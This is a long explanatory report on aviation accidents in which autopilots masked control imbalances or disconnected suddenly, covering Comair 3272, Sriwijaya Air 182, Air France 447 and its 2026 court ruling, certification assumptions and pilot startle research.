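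The autopilot was making a left turn. As the speed fell, the aircraft banked further left than the turn required, and the autopilot applied right wheel to oppose it. The bank kept growing, and at about 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected automatically, at almost the same time as the stall warning began. The right-wheel correction ended, and within a few seconds the aircraft had rolled past vertical. It hit the ground near Monroe, Michigan, less than half a minute after the disconnection, killing all 29 people on board.

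The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the bank, realised that the aircraft was handling differently, and increased speed in time. Nobody can test that directly, but the autopilot was turning the wheel to the right during a left turn, and a pilot would have had to do the same. The investigators placed most of the blame on the FAA's certification standards for icing and its failure to require adequate minimum speeds.

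### Sriwijaya Air 182: a right turn that became a left one

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 was climbing out of Jakarta with 62 people on board. The autothrottle tried to pull both thrust levers back to reduce power, but friction in the mechanism held the right one at climb power. The autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever back further. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces much of the final report by the KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, which describes what happened next almost second by second.

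The crew had selected a right turn to a heading of 075 degrees. The uneven thrust was pushing the aircraft to the left, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right and kept it there. At 07:39:40 the wheel was 19 degrees to the right and the aircraft was still banked 15 degrees to the right, as intended. Eight seconds later the wings were level, although the aircraft had only reached a heading of 046 degrees. It then began to bank left, and by 07:39:59 it was banked 24 degrees, with the wheel still about 19 degrees to the right.

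Neither pilot reacted. They were calling out altitudes and receiving a new clearance to 13,000 feet. The captain was probably looking at the panel where he would select the new altitude when a "bank angle" warning sounded at 07:40:03. The aircraft was banked 37 degrees to the left. Two seconds after the warning, the captain pressed the trim switch on his control wheel, which disconnected the autopilot.

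He then turned the wheel left for four seconds, which steepened the bank. The KNKT thought he might have believed the aircraft was banking too far to the right. He had asked for a right turn, and the wheel was turned to the right. A moving control wheel normally helps pilots see what the autopilot is doing, but here it may have reinforced that mistake. It showed the autopilot's correction, and he could see how the aircraft was responding only on the attitude display.

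The left engine was close to idle by this time, and the right one was still at climb power. The captain reversed the wheel, but according to *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, nobody pulled the right thrust lever back until about 15 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The recording ended eight seconds later. The descent had begun at about 10,700 feet.

The same captain had had this problem on 15 March 2020, when he was monitoring and the co-pilot noticed that the aircraft would not turn right as selected. The co-pilot disconnected the autopilot and flew the turn by hand, and the captain then found the left thrust lever at idle. satcom.guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022), by former Boeing avionics engineer Peter Lemme, draws on the KNKT's review of earlier flights, which found seven occasions when the thrust levers had split. In five of them, the right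 lever freed itself and the crew never knew. On another flight, two days before the accident, the pilots first noticed that one fuel tank was emptying faster than the other. No crew reported any of the seven, so the engineers kept looking for an electrical fault and cleaning connectors.

The three accidents look like this at the moment of disconnection:

| Flight | Cause of the imbalance | Bank | Control wheel | How the autopilot disconnected | Time left |
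|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Right outer engine without power | About 64° right | About 20° left | Captain, to lower the nose faster | Recovered after about 2 min 20 s |
| Comair 3272 | Ice on the wings | About 45° left | To the right | Automatically | Less than 30 s |
| Sriwijaya Air 182 | Left engine near idle, right at climb power | More than 37° left | About 19° right | Captain, with the trim switch | 23 s |

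China Airlines 006 had the steepest bank of the three, and it survived mainly because it started from 41,000 feet.

### "Bark before bite"

The standard disconnection warning would have come too late on all these flights, because it sounds when the autopilot's correction is already disappearing. In its 2001 policy, the FAA therefore asked for an earlier alert, with a sound and a visual caution, when a condition is making it unsafe for the autopilot to continue or would make a takeover exceptionally difficult. The FAA called this "bark before bite" in its later guidance on flight guidance systems. Wherever possible, the crew should have time to put their hands on the controls and address the cause, for example by changing the thrust or trim.

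The guidance describes several signs of a growing problem. An autopilot that holds a large roll command for a long time is probably compensating for ice, or for uneven thrust or fuel. A sustained pitch command, or trim that keeps running, points to a similar problem in pitch. Besides the alerts for excessive bank and pitch, the 2001 policy suggests a low-speed alert, for example at roughly 1.07 to 1.2 times the stalling speed, which is 107 to 120 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 100.

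An alert based on the roll command can come much earlier than one based on bank. In the invented example, an alert at 15 degrees of wheel would sound after about 37 seconds, with the wings still level and 27 seconds left before disconnection. An alert at 30 degrees of bank would leave less than three seconds. The recorded flights show a similar difference. On China Airlines 006, the wheel reached the autopilot's limit 67 seconds before the captain disconnected. On Sriwijaya 182, the wheel was already 19 degrees to the right 25 seconds before disconnection, while the bank warning came two seconds before. Even with a ten-second delay to rule out brief commands, a wheel alert would have given the Sriwijaya crew about 15 seconds before disconnection.

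Bank alerts are still needed, because a faulty autopilot can roll the aircraft without holding any correction. The FAA's policy refers to an incident in which an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet rolled so slowly that the crew noticed only when failure lights came on and they checked their instruments. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and came close to the speed of sound before they regained control. The details match those of an incident involving a Boeing 747 freighter flying from New York to Anchorage in December 1991, the subject of the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-92-31 through -35* (1992). Investigators found that an autopilot failure could produce a roll too slow for the crew to feel.

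Manufacturers and others who commented on the draft policy raised some reasonable objections. One feared that crews would monitor less if they could count on an alert. The FAA replied that the alert was an extra safeguard for a vigilant crew, like a ground proximity warning, and that pilots sometimes miss even obvious cues. Several pointed out that some of the proposed conditions occur in normal flight, so the alerts could become a nuisance. Disconnection thresholds pose the same problem. The FAA left manufacturers to choose alert thresholds that would avoid it. The FAA also warned that one problem could set off a series of alerts, making the important one hard to notice.

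An earlier alert might not have saved these aircraft. The China Airlines crew was already dealing with an engine failure, and people under that kind of workload miss alerts. But the crew apparently did not know that the autopilot could not apply any more control, so the alert would have given them new information.

### Why the autopilot should sometimes stay engaged

The FAA's policy cautions that disconnecting an autopilot when it reaches the limit of its authority "may not be the safest autopilot response for all cases", particularly when the aircraft is badly out of trim. At that limit, the autopilot is still cancelling most of the imbalance. In the invented example, it supplies 20 of the 26 degrees of wheel the aircraft needs. Disconnecting removes all 20 at once, and the pilot, who may not be holding the wheel, must supply the full 26. If the autopilot stays engaged and the crew get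 an alert, they can remove the cause or take hold of the controls before it disconnects.

The early alert is for conditions that last or build up over time. Under the FAA's final text, an autopilot should still disconnect immediately, with no alert beforehand, when its own servo or processor fails. Some commenters on the draft had thought that the FAA wanted autopilots to stay engaged for a while after any fault, which would let a runaway servo do more damage.

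The autothrottle computer on the 737 that crashed near Jakarta had a monitor that worked on a similar principle. It compared the thrust of the two engines and checked whether the autopilot was using the spoilers to hold the wings level. If both checks indicated uneven thrust, the monitor disconnected the autothrottle and left the autopilot on. This stops the imbalance from growing and keeps the autopilot's correction in place. An FAA directive had required the improved computer on this generation of 737s since 2001, because uneven thrust had caused excessive banks.

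On Sriwijaya 182, the monitor should have acted at 07:39:40, when Boeing calculated that the spoilers had moved 3.7 degrees, more than the required 2.5. It acted at 07:40:10, five seconds after the captain disconnected the autopilot. According to AeroInside, the computer was probably receiving too low a spoiler reading, perhaps because of a badly adjusted sensor. satcom.guru argues that if the monitor had worked, the autopilot would have had enough roll control left and the crew would not have lost control. The recorded timing supports this, since the aircraft was still banking to the right at 07:39:40 and the left engine lost much of its remaining power afterwards. Boeing has since told operators of these older 737s to inspect the spoiler sensors repeatedly.

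### Hand-flying in severe icing

Pilots of some turboprops have received seemingly opposite advice. In October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 rolled out of control near Roselawn, Indiana, after ice built up on its wings, killing all 68 people on board. ABC News' *Cockpit audio indicates de-icing problems in deadly Brazil plane crash last month* reports that the FAA then told pilots of ATRs and similar aircraft not to use the autopilot in icing conditions. After Comair 3272, the NTSB went further, recommending that turboprop crews fly by hand whenever they switched on their anti-icing systems.

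The case for this advice is strongest on aircraft where the pilot feels the air forces on the ailerons through the control wheel, such as the Roselawn aircraft. CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre, summarises the American finding that ice had formed behind the inflatable de-icing strips on the wings and disturbed the airflow so much that the forces on the ailerons reversed. Air normally pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral, but here it pulled the aileron further away. A pilot holding the wheel may feel such a change begin, whereas an autopilot silently resists it until reaching a limit.

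Hand-flying also fully occupies one pilot, which leaves the crew less attention for finding a way out of the ice, talking to air traffic control, managing the de-icing equipment and watching the speed, often in cloud and turbulence. It helps detect ice only if the pilot recognises an unfamiliar force on the controls as a sign of it, and a slow change may feel like ordinary drift in the trim. A rule requiring hand-flying in every light encounter with ice would add this workload to a great many flights to catch a rare danger.

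The two pieces of advice apply at different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. A pilot who disconnects on entering severe icing takes over an aircraft that is nearly in trim and feels the imbalance grow. In the invented example, that means 4 degrees of wheel after ten seconds. The FAA's caution is about an unexpected automatic disconnection much later, when the autopilot is holding 20 degrees of wheel. The problem arises when the autopilot stays on in severe ice, without an alert, until it disconnects.

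Crews who have delayed disconnecting the autopilot need to hold the wheel firmly before they do so, and be ready for a strong roll. According to CENIPA, when the autopilot on an ATR 72 disconnects in a turn, the ailerons move to the position where the air forces on them balance. With ice on the wing, that position may be far from where the autopilot was holding them. Lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack usually matters more than levelling the wings quickly, because an iced wing can stall at a smaller angle than a clean one.

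An alert or a pilot's sense of touch can reveal ice, but the crew still have to leave the icing conditions. On 9 August 2024, Voepass flight 2283, an ATR 72, stalled at 17,000 feet over the Brazilian state of São Paulo and fell in a flat spin, killing all 62 people on board. CENIPA's final report, published in July 2026, records a large loss of speed and several warnings and cautions before the stall. These visible signs make the accident a poor example of masking, although the aircraft's autopilot disconnects only when the stall warning begins and could in principle have hidden the effects of the ice until then. UKFSC's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight*, a summary for flight safety specialists, lists an ineffective crew response to the loss of performance among the causes, along with a known defect in the de-icing system.

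The aircraft even had a performance monitor designed to alert the crew when ice was degrading its performance. European regulators made this ATR system mandatory in 2009. The French aviation authority had recommended it in 2005 after reviewing earlier icing events, in which some crews had not realised how serious the ice was and others had known but decided to carry on.

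## Air France 447: from blocked speed sensors to a stall

The autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after the aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings. The Airbus A330 was otherwise flying normally, level at 35,000 feet in light turbulence with its engines working. The three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute later, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

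Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) draws on the flight recorders they recovered. The flight had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris and was crossing the belt of storms near the equator at night when the autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying had 2,936 flight hours and the pilot monitoring had 6,547. The captain had made the pilot flying his deputy, although he was the less experienced of the two, but had never said so in front of both co-pilots.

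The pilot flying was uneasy about the weather and had repeatedly talked about climbing out of the cloud, but the air was warmer than forecast, which limited how high the aircraft could go. The crew instead turned 12 degrees left and slowed from Mach 0.82 to about 0.80.

### How ice crystals produced a false airspeed

At high altitude, ice crystals bounce off the outside of a pitot probe without leaving visible ice, but some enter the opening. If they arrive faster than the heater and drains can remove them, they pile up inside the tube. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the displayed speed drops although the aircraft has not slowed. The probe usually clears within a minute or two.

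In an example from the BEA, an A330 is flying at Mach 0.8 and its speed display shows 272 knots. If ice lowers the measured Mach number to 0.3, the displayed speed falls to 97 knots. The altimeter also reads about 300 feet low, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure.

The icing rules for certifying the probes covered supercooled water droplets at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to minus 40 degrees Celsius. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet, and ice crystals blocked its probes. Airbus' own specification was stricter and included ice crystals, but it was based on crystals a millimetre across. No wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet at that altitude.

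### Why the autopilot, autothrust and protections went within seconds

Three air data units each calculate airspeed from a different probe. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three values. One blocked probe has little effect on that value, but two can make it wrong. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject them as well and switch to alternate law.

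A separate monitor is meant to catch two probes icing up together. It changes the control law if the speed the computers are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Slowing an aircraft that fast would take a braking force of about one and a half times its weight, so such a drop suggests that the probes are at fault.

On flight 447, speed 2 fell between 02:10:03.5 and 02:10:05, and speed 1 fell for less than a second in the same period. This triggered the monitor, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The autopilot runs on separate guidance computers, which need at least two valid air data units. The computer controlling the engaged autopilot rejected units 1 and 2, so the autopilot disconnected. Speed 3 fell at 02:10:07, leaving the other guidance computer without enough valid data too. Within about four seconds, the autothrust had also disconnected and the flight director's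 cues had disappeared.

Each system worked as designed, but together they made the aircraft harder to fly. In normal law, an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removed that protection and stayed in force after the speed readings recovered. It also made the stick move the roll controls directly, so the aircraft responded differently than the pilot was used to. The autothrust had just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft, so thrust stayed locked at 84 per cent fan speed, while level flight needed about 95 per cent.

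### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The recorded data and the translated cockpit recording give this sequence:

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft, about 275 kt; rolls 8° right in two seconds | Autopilot disconnects. Pilot flying: "I have the controls." He pulls back and left |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | Nose rising; false speeds on the displays, as low as 60 kt on the left | Two very short stall warnings. Pilot monitoring: "What is that?" |
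| 02:10:16 | Pitch on its way to 11° | Pilot monitoring: "We've lost the speeds." Pilot flying moves the stick almost from stop to stop in roll |
| 02:10:23 | Climbing at about 6,000 ft/min | Pilot monitoring is reading out fault messages |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Nears 37,000 ft; left speed display becomes correct at 223 kt | Pilot monitoring: "According to all three you're climbing." Pilot flying pushes forward several times |
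| 02:10:49 | Pitch just above 6°, angle of attack just under 5° | Pilot flying has reduced thrust slightly. Pilot monitoring starts calling the captain |
| 02:10:51 | About 37,500 ft, angle of attack about 6° | Continuous stall warning. Pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 02:11:06 | 185 kt; height then peaks at about 38,000 ft, with pitch and angle of attack at 16° | Pilot flying keeps pulling back |
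| 02:11:37 | Descending in the stall | Pilot flying has no control "at all". Pilot monitoring takes over; pilot flying takes control back almost at once |
| 02:11:42 | About 35,000 ft, soon falling at 10,000 ft/min; angle of attack above 40° | Captain returns. Stall warning stops seconds later |
| 02:12:02 | Engines at idle setting | Pilot flying: "I have no more displays" |
| About 02:12:17 | Angle of attack decreases; speeds become valid | Pilot flying pushes forward. Stall warning returns |
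| 02:13:32 | Approaching 10,000 ft | About 15 seconds later, both co-pilots move their sticks at once |
| 02:14:28 | Falling at 10,912 ft/min, ground speed 107 kt, nose 16° up | Recordings end |

In the last second, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or roughly 108 knots, about as fast as it was moving forward. Its nose was still above the horizon, so air was meeting the wings at a steep angle from below.

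Climbing slowed the aircraft. In a standard atmosphere, Mach 0.8 at 35,000 feet is a true airspeed of about 461 knots, or 237 metres per second. An aircraft that trades speed for 3,000 feet (914 metres) of height, with no other gain or loss of energy, slows to √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914), or about 196 metres per second (380 knots). Drag slowed flight 447 further. Its displayed airspeed, which is lower than true airspeed in thin air, fell from about 275 knots to 185.

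In cruise at Mach 0.8, the aircraft's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, a margin of about 40 knots. Each extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a speed loss of about 5 knots near the ground but about 25 knots in cruise.

According to a simulation for the investigators, the aircraft would have rolled gradually if the pilot flying had left the stick alone, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The BEA could explain why he first pulled back on the stick. Turbulence had just lowered the nose by 2 degrees, his altimeter showed a false loss of about 300 feet, he was startled, and Air France had not trained him to fly by hand at high altitude. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat and suggested, among other possibilities, that he was preoccupied with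 controlling the roll or was carrying out a climb he had already wanted to make.

His inputs also caused the automatic trim to move the horizontal tail. After the continuous stall warning began, the tail went from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The A330 has another control law, for extreme attitudes, that stops automatic trimming, but it never activated. Because the computers had rejected all the air data, only the aircraft's attitude or motion could have activated it, and neither met the conditions.

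### A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

In alternate law, the stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold, which falls as the Mach number rises. When ice made all three Mach numbers falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle. This is probably why the first two warnings lasted less than a second each. The BEA calculated that the warning should have continued until about 02:10:15 and sounded again two seconds later. The blocked probes therefore cut the warning short just as the pilot flying was pulling the nose up.

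The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. At an angle of attack of 40 degrees, the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the vanes need enough airflow to work properly. This prevents false warnings, but the designers had not provided for an aircraft in flight at that angle of attack.

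From then on, the warning could mislead a pilot about which way to move the stick. When the pilot flying pushed forward at about 02:12:17, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. Someone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing forward caused the stall. The warning came back ten times after 02:11:45, and twice he made a nose-up input around the same time.

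The crew had already heard the stall warning for 54 seconds without lowering the nose, so its later silence did not cause the stall. The silence mainly reduced the chance of recovery, especially by making it harder for the captain to understand the situation. When he returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling, the stall warning kept starting and stopping, and his two colleagues could not tell him what had happened.

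Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. An alert that the aircraft had left its selected altitude had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. One of them, possibly trying to silence this alert, pressed a lit button that cancels cautions instead of the unlit button next to it that would have stopped the sound. The aircraft was also shaking as the airflow separated from its wings. The pilot flying may have taken this for a sign of excessive speed, since he later said he had the impression that "we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have believed, as many pilots did, that this kind of aircraft could not stall.

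### What the computers detected and what the pilots had to infer

The monitor that changed the control law was designed for probe icing, and its maintenance message referred to pairs of pitot probes. The ECAM, the crew's central fault display, had no equivalent message.

| Subject | What the computers detected | What the crew saw or heard | What the crew had to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | A sudden drop typical of iced probes | Odd or missing speeds, and messages about other systems | That the speeds were false and a specific procedure applied |
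| Protections | The change to alternate law | A text message and small changes on the flight displays | That the aircraft could now stall |
| Angle of attack | Readings from three vanes | A stall warning, but no figure | That the warning was genuine |
| Vertical path | The flight director's return in a climbing mode | Reappearing cues and a changed mode label | That the cues no longer led back to 35,000 feet |

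The ECAM displayed a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. A pilot without a reliable speed reading could easily conclude that the danger was flying too fast.

The flight director was more misleading. Nobody had switched it off, so its cues reappeared whenever two airspeed readings agreed. It came back in vertical-speed mode, with the aircraft's climb rate at that moment as its target. Between 02:10:26 and 02:10:36 the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. When the continuous stall warning began, the target was 1,400 feet per minute and the cue was to raise the nose slightly. The BEA thought the pilot flying was probably trying to follow it. The unreliable-airspeed procedure would have prevented this, because it begins by switching off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust.

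Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the crew recognised that they had lost airspeed indications, but they never connected this with the procedure. The pilot monitoring went back to the ECAM for an explanation, then switched the right-hand speed display to unit 3, which was still giving a false speed. His colleague went longer without a valid airspeed as a result, because the unit previously feeding that display was about to recover.

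### What thirteen other crews did

People who blame the pilots argue that any competent crew would have kept control. The best evidence on this is the BEA's study of thirteen other cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law, though in one case the change to alternate law was only temporary. False speeds lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds. All the crews kept their aircraft within the flight envelope and got the autopilot back.

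The altitude of the thirteen aircraft varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. Nine of the aircraft gave stall warnings, and five crews responded by descending, in one case by 3,500 feet. The pilots at the controls concentrated on the flight path and either held a normal cruise attitude or descended. This supports the critics on one point, that Flight 447's sustained climb was not a normal response to the failure.

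But these crews did not diagnose the problem well either. Four did not identify it as unreliable airspeed. Neither the data nor the pilots' accounts showed that any of the thirteen crews had applied the procedure, or even the few steps they were supposed to know by heart. No crew set the 5-degree pitch those steps call for. Most crews who heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, as flight 447's co-pilots may have. Two crews re-engaged an autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The thirteen crews kept control mainly because they left the pitch more or less alone while the probes cleared.

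Thirteen safe outcomes are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If one crew in ten lost control after this failure, thirteen safe outcomes in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time. The study also included only cases for which investigators had a crew report, so it could not include accidents that killed the pilots.

A fourteenth case came closer to disaster. On 12 November 2003, at least two pitot probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, a first reaction much like that on flight 447. The nose rose to 13 degrees above the horizon, and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. Unlike the crew of flight 447, they pushed forward hard at each stall warning, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

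Crews on other types had lost control after similar failures. In December 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbed out of New York with its pitot heating off, and ice blocked the probes. The crew saw very high airspeed readings, mistook the stall warning for a sign of flying too fast, and raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. In February 1996, a blocked probe made the captain's airspeed indicator read too high on a Birgenair Boeing 757. The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced power, and the crew did not recover the aircraft.

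The investigators' human factors group asked whether another crew would have responded the same way. It concluded that any pilots would naturally have been surprised by the disconnection, and that failing to apply the procedure was not particular to this crew. It did not conclude the same about the continued nose-up inputs. So a typical crew would probably have survived the failure without understanding the situation or following the procedure.

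### Training, probes and the "major" classification

All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so. In that exercise the speeds drifted together, no fault messages appeared, and the aircraft was at low altitude. Pilots told the investigators that they expected the failure in the exercise and felt little or no surprise. Flight 447's crew faced a sudden failure at high altitude with a stream of fault messages, which may be why they did not recognise it as the same problem.

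Stall training was also limited. Pilots practised the approach to a stall at low altitude when they first qualified on the A320, and did not repeat it when they moved to the A330. Simulators could not reproduce a developed stall because their data covered only the known flight envelope. An Airbus training manual stated that the aircraft's protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. At a conference in December 2008, Airbus warned airlines that pilots could confuse a stall with shaking at high speed, but did not add that this shaking does not occur on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

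The probes already had a long history of problems. In 2001, France's aviation authority ordered airlines to replace the A330's original model. In September 2007, Airbus recommended replacing one of the approved successors, made by Thales, with a newer Thales probe that it described as better in heavy rain and severe icing. Airbus dropped the icing claim from a revised notice in November 2008. Three months later, Thales found that the newer probe performed better in the icing conditions it could test. It is unknown whether the newer probe would have kept working on flight 447, since those tests could not reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets in flight.

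Airbus learned of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008, in which at least two probes had probably become blocked. It classified the failure as "major", below the level that would have obliged it to notify the regulator of each case. EASA reviewed the cases and, on 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, told the French authority that it saw no need to make new probes mandatory.

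The classification depended on crews having trained for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but the later study found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had used it. Each incident ended safely, which seemed to confirm that the failure was manageable, but the crews had not handled it the way the safety analysis assumed. This is the strongest argument against blaming the accident on two pilots alone.

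The BEA does not assign blame. Its summary of the causes lists the iced probes first, followed by five items about the crew. The crew made unsuitable control inputs, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, recognised the climb late, did not respond to the approaching stall, and did not diagnose the stall once it had happened. Elsewhere in the report, the BEA criticises training, the displays and the way information about incidents reached pilots. It made 41 recommendations, and this accident and others led to changes in later aircraft and training programmes.

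### The French courts

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but the Cour d'appel de Paris, the city's court of appeal, sent Airbus and Air France to trial in 2021, according to the court's own chronology (2026). A lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), and prosecutors appealed.

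On 21 May 2026, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. Its reasons are in Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), which lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France:

| Company | Fault found by the court |
|---|---|
| Airbus | The ECAM gave no general message explaining the failure in its first seconds |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident |
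| Airbus | It rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous" |
| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the risk |
| Air France | Its training did not prepare crews for this situation |
| Air France | It took too little account of its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009 |

The court rejected Airbus' argument that only the pilots' mistakes caused the accident. It held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that led to the deaths. Dawn's report from the court, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), quotes the stronger statement that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible".

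The recorded data support some of these findings better than others. A clear message about airspeed could have directed the crew to the procedure, and they had 46 seconds to use it between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Just before that warning, the pitch had fallen to about 6 degrees and the aircraft was not yet stalled. But the crew would have had to notice the message amid the alarms, and they already knew they had lost the airspeed readings.

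The effect of a better stall procedure is harder to judge, because the crew never said they were in a stall. The procedure at the time already required pilots to reduce the angle of attack while adding full thrust, but the pilot flying only added thrust. The court cites experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The investigators thought that shortly afterwards, by about 31,500 feet, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have regained control.

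The finding on the "major" rating is better supported, because crews had rarely used the procedure. According to the court, a "hazardous" rating would have allowed EASA to order changes to procedures and training, and would have made it possible to ground the aircraft.

In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), SNPL, France's main pilots' union, welcomed the conviction. Air France and Airbus both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' submissions, the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and asks for a review of the legal questions. Air France, in a statement quoted in Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, pointed out that earlier decisions had twice ruled out its criminal liability.

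## How pilots cope when control comes back to them

When an autopilot disconnects by itself, a pilot has to notice, take the controls, stabilise the aircraft, diagnose the problem and choose a procedure. Stabilising comes before diagnosing because an aircraft that is rolling or climbing steeply can leave its flight envelope before anyone finds the cause. Crews have run into trouble at every step:

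| Step | What the pilot needs | What happened to one crew |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning that gets through | An A340 captain took 99 seconds to realise that the autopilot had disconnected |
| Take the controls | One pilot flying, and both knowing which | Both co-pilots of Air France 447 moved their sticks at once |
| Stabilise | A control movement in the right direction and of the right size | The captain of Sriwijaya Air 182 first turned the wheel the wrong way |
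| Diagnose | Trust in the instruments that are working | The pilots of China Airlines 006 thought their attitude displays had failed |
| Choose a procedure | A procedure that fits | The crew of a Lufthansa A321 found none for two frozen sensors |

### The delay that certification tests assume

Manufacturers have to show that pilots can recover from an autopilot failure without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force on the controls. Test pilots know the failure is coming, so the FAA asks them to wait before they respond. The wait consists of recognition, the time until a pilot flying on instruments would realise they need to act, and reaction, the time from then until the recovery begins.

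A hardover is a failure that quickly moves a control to the end of its travel. Recognition of a hardover should normally take at least one second. The pilot may recognise it from the aircraft's motion or from an alert, but movement of the control column or wheel alone does not count. The reaction time depends on how closely the pilot is likely to be watching:

| Phase of flight | Assumed reaction time | Total delay after a hardover |
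|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds | At least 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
| Approach | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
| Final part of the landing, below about 80 feet | None | At least 1 second |

Because of these delays, designers must limit how violently a failure can move the aircraft. Suppose a hardover rolls an aircraft at 10 degrees per second. In cruise, the bank goes from wings level to 40 degrees before the pilot acts. In a turn at 30 degrees of bank, it reaches 50 degrees. The FAA wants the bank in a manoeuvring test to stay within 60 degrees, so in this turn the failure must not roll the aircraft faster than 15 degrees per second.

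Slow failures have no fixed recognition time. In cruise, the manufacturer can assume that the altitude alert will draw the pilots' attention to a slow climb or descent, but no similar alert warns them of a slow roll unless the aircraft has a bank alert.

The test measures whether the aircraft leaves a pilot enough time to respond, and assumes that the pilot then responds correctly. It covers faults in the autopilot itself, not takeovers caused by unreliable airspeed.

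### What startle and surprise do to the response

Startle is a reflex followed by stress. A sudden, intense stimulus makes people blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows, typically within a tenth of a second (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). If the threat continues, the heart beats faster and attention can narrow.

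People are surprised when events contradict what they expect. They then have to replace their explanation of the situation with a new one, which researchers call reframing. A display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling them, while lightning in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot who expected it.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same simulated stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they did not. All of them had just practised stall recoveries. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun, then asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While the pilots were looking at the scale, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in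 five seconds and the trim moved nose-up.

On average, pilots who expected the stall made their first control input 2.0 seconds after the tailwind began. Surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds, about as long as the FAA allows for a hardover in cruise. The spread of the results suggests that roughly one surprised pilot in five needed more than five seconds. The comparison with the FAA's figure is rough, because the tailwind took time to build up and part of the delay came from pilots looking away from their displays. But pilots in cruise often look away too, and some participants called the distraction very realistic.

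Surprise had a larger effect on what the pilots did. The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
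| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot did better when surprised. One said he "had to think for a moment and regain control". Still, every pilot recovered safely, and surprise added only about 190 feet to an average height loss of 1,500 feet. The pilots also made many mistakes when they knew what was coming, so their practice beforehand had not made them fully proficient. Surprise might affect better-trained pilots less.

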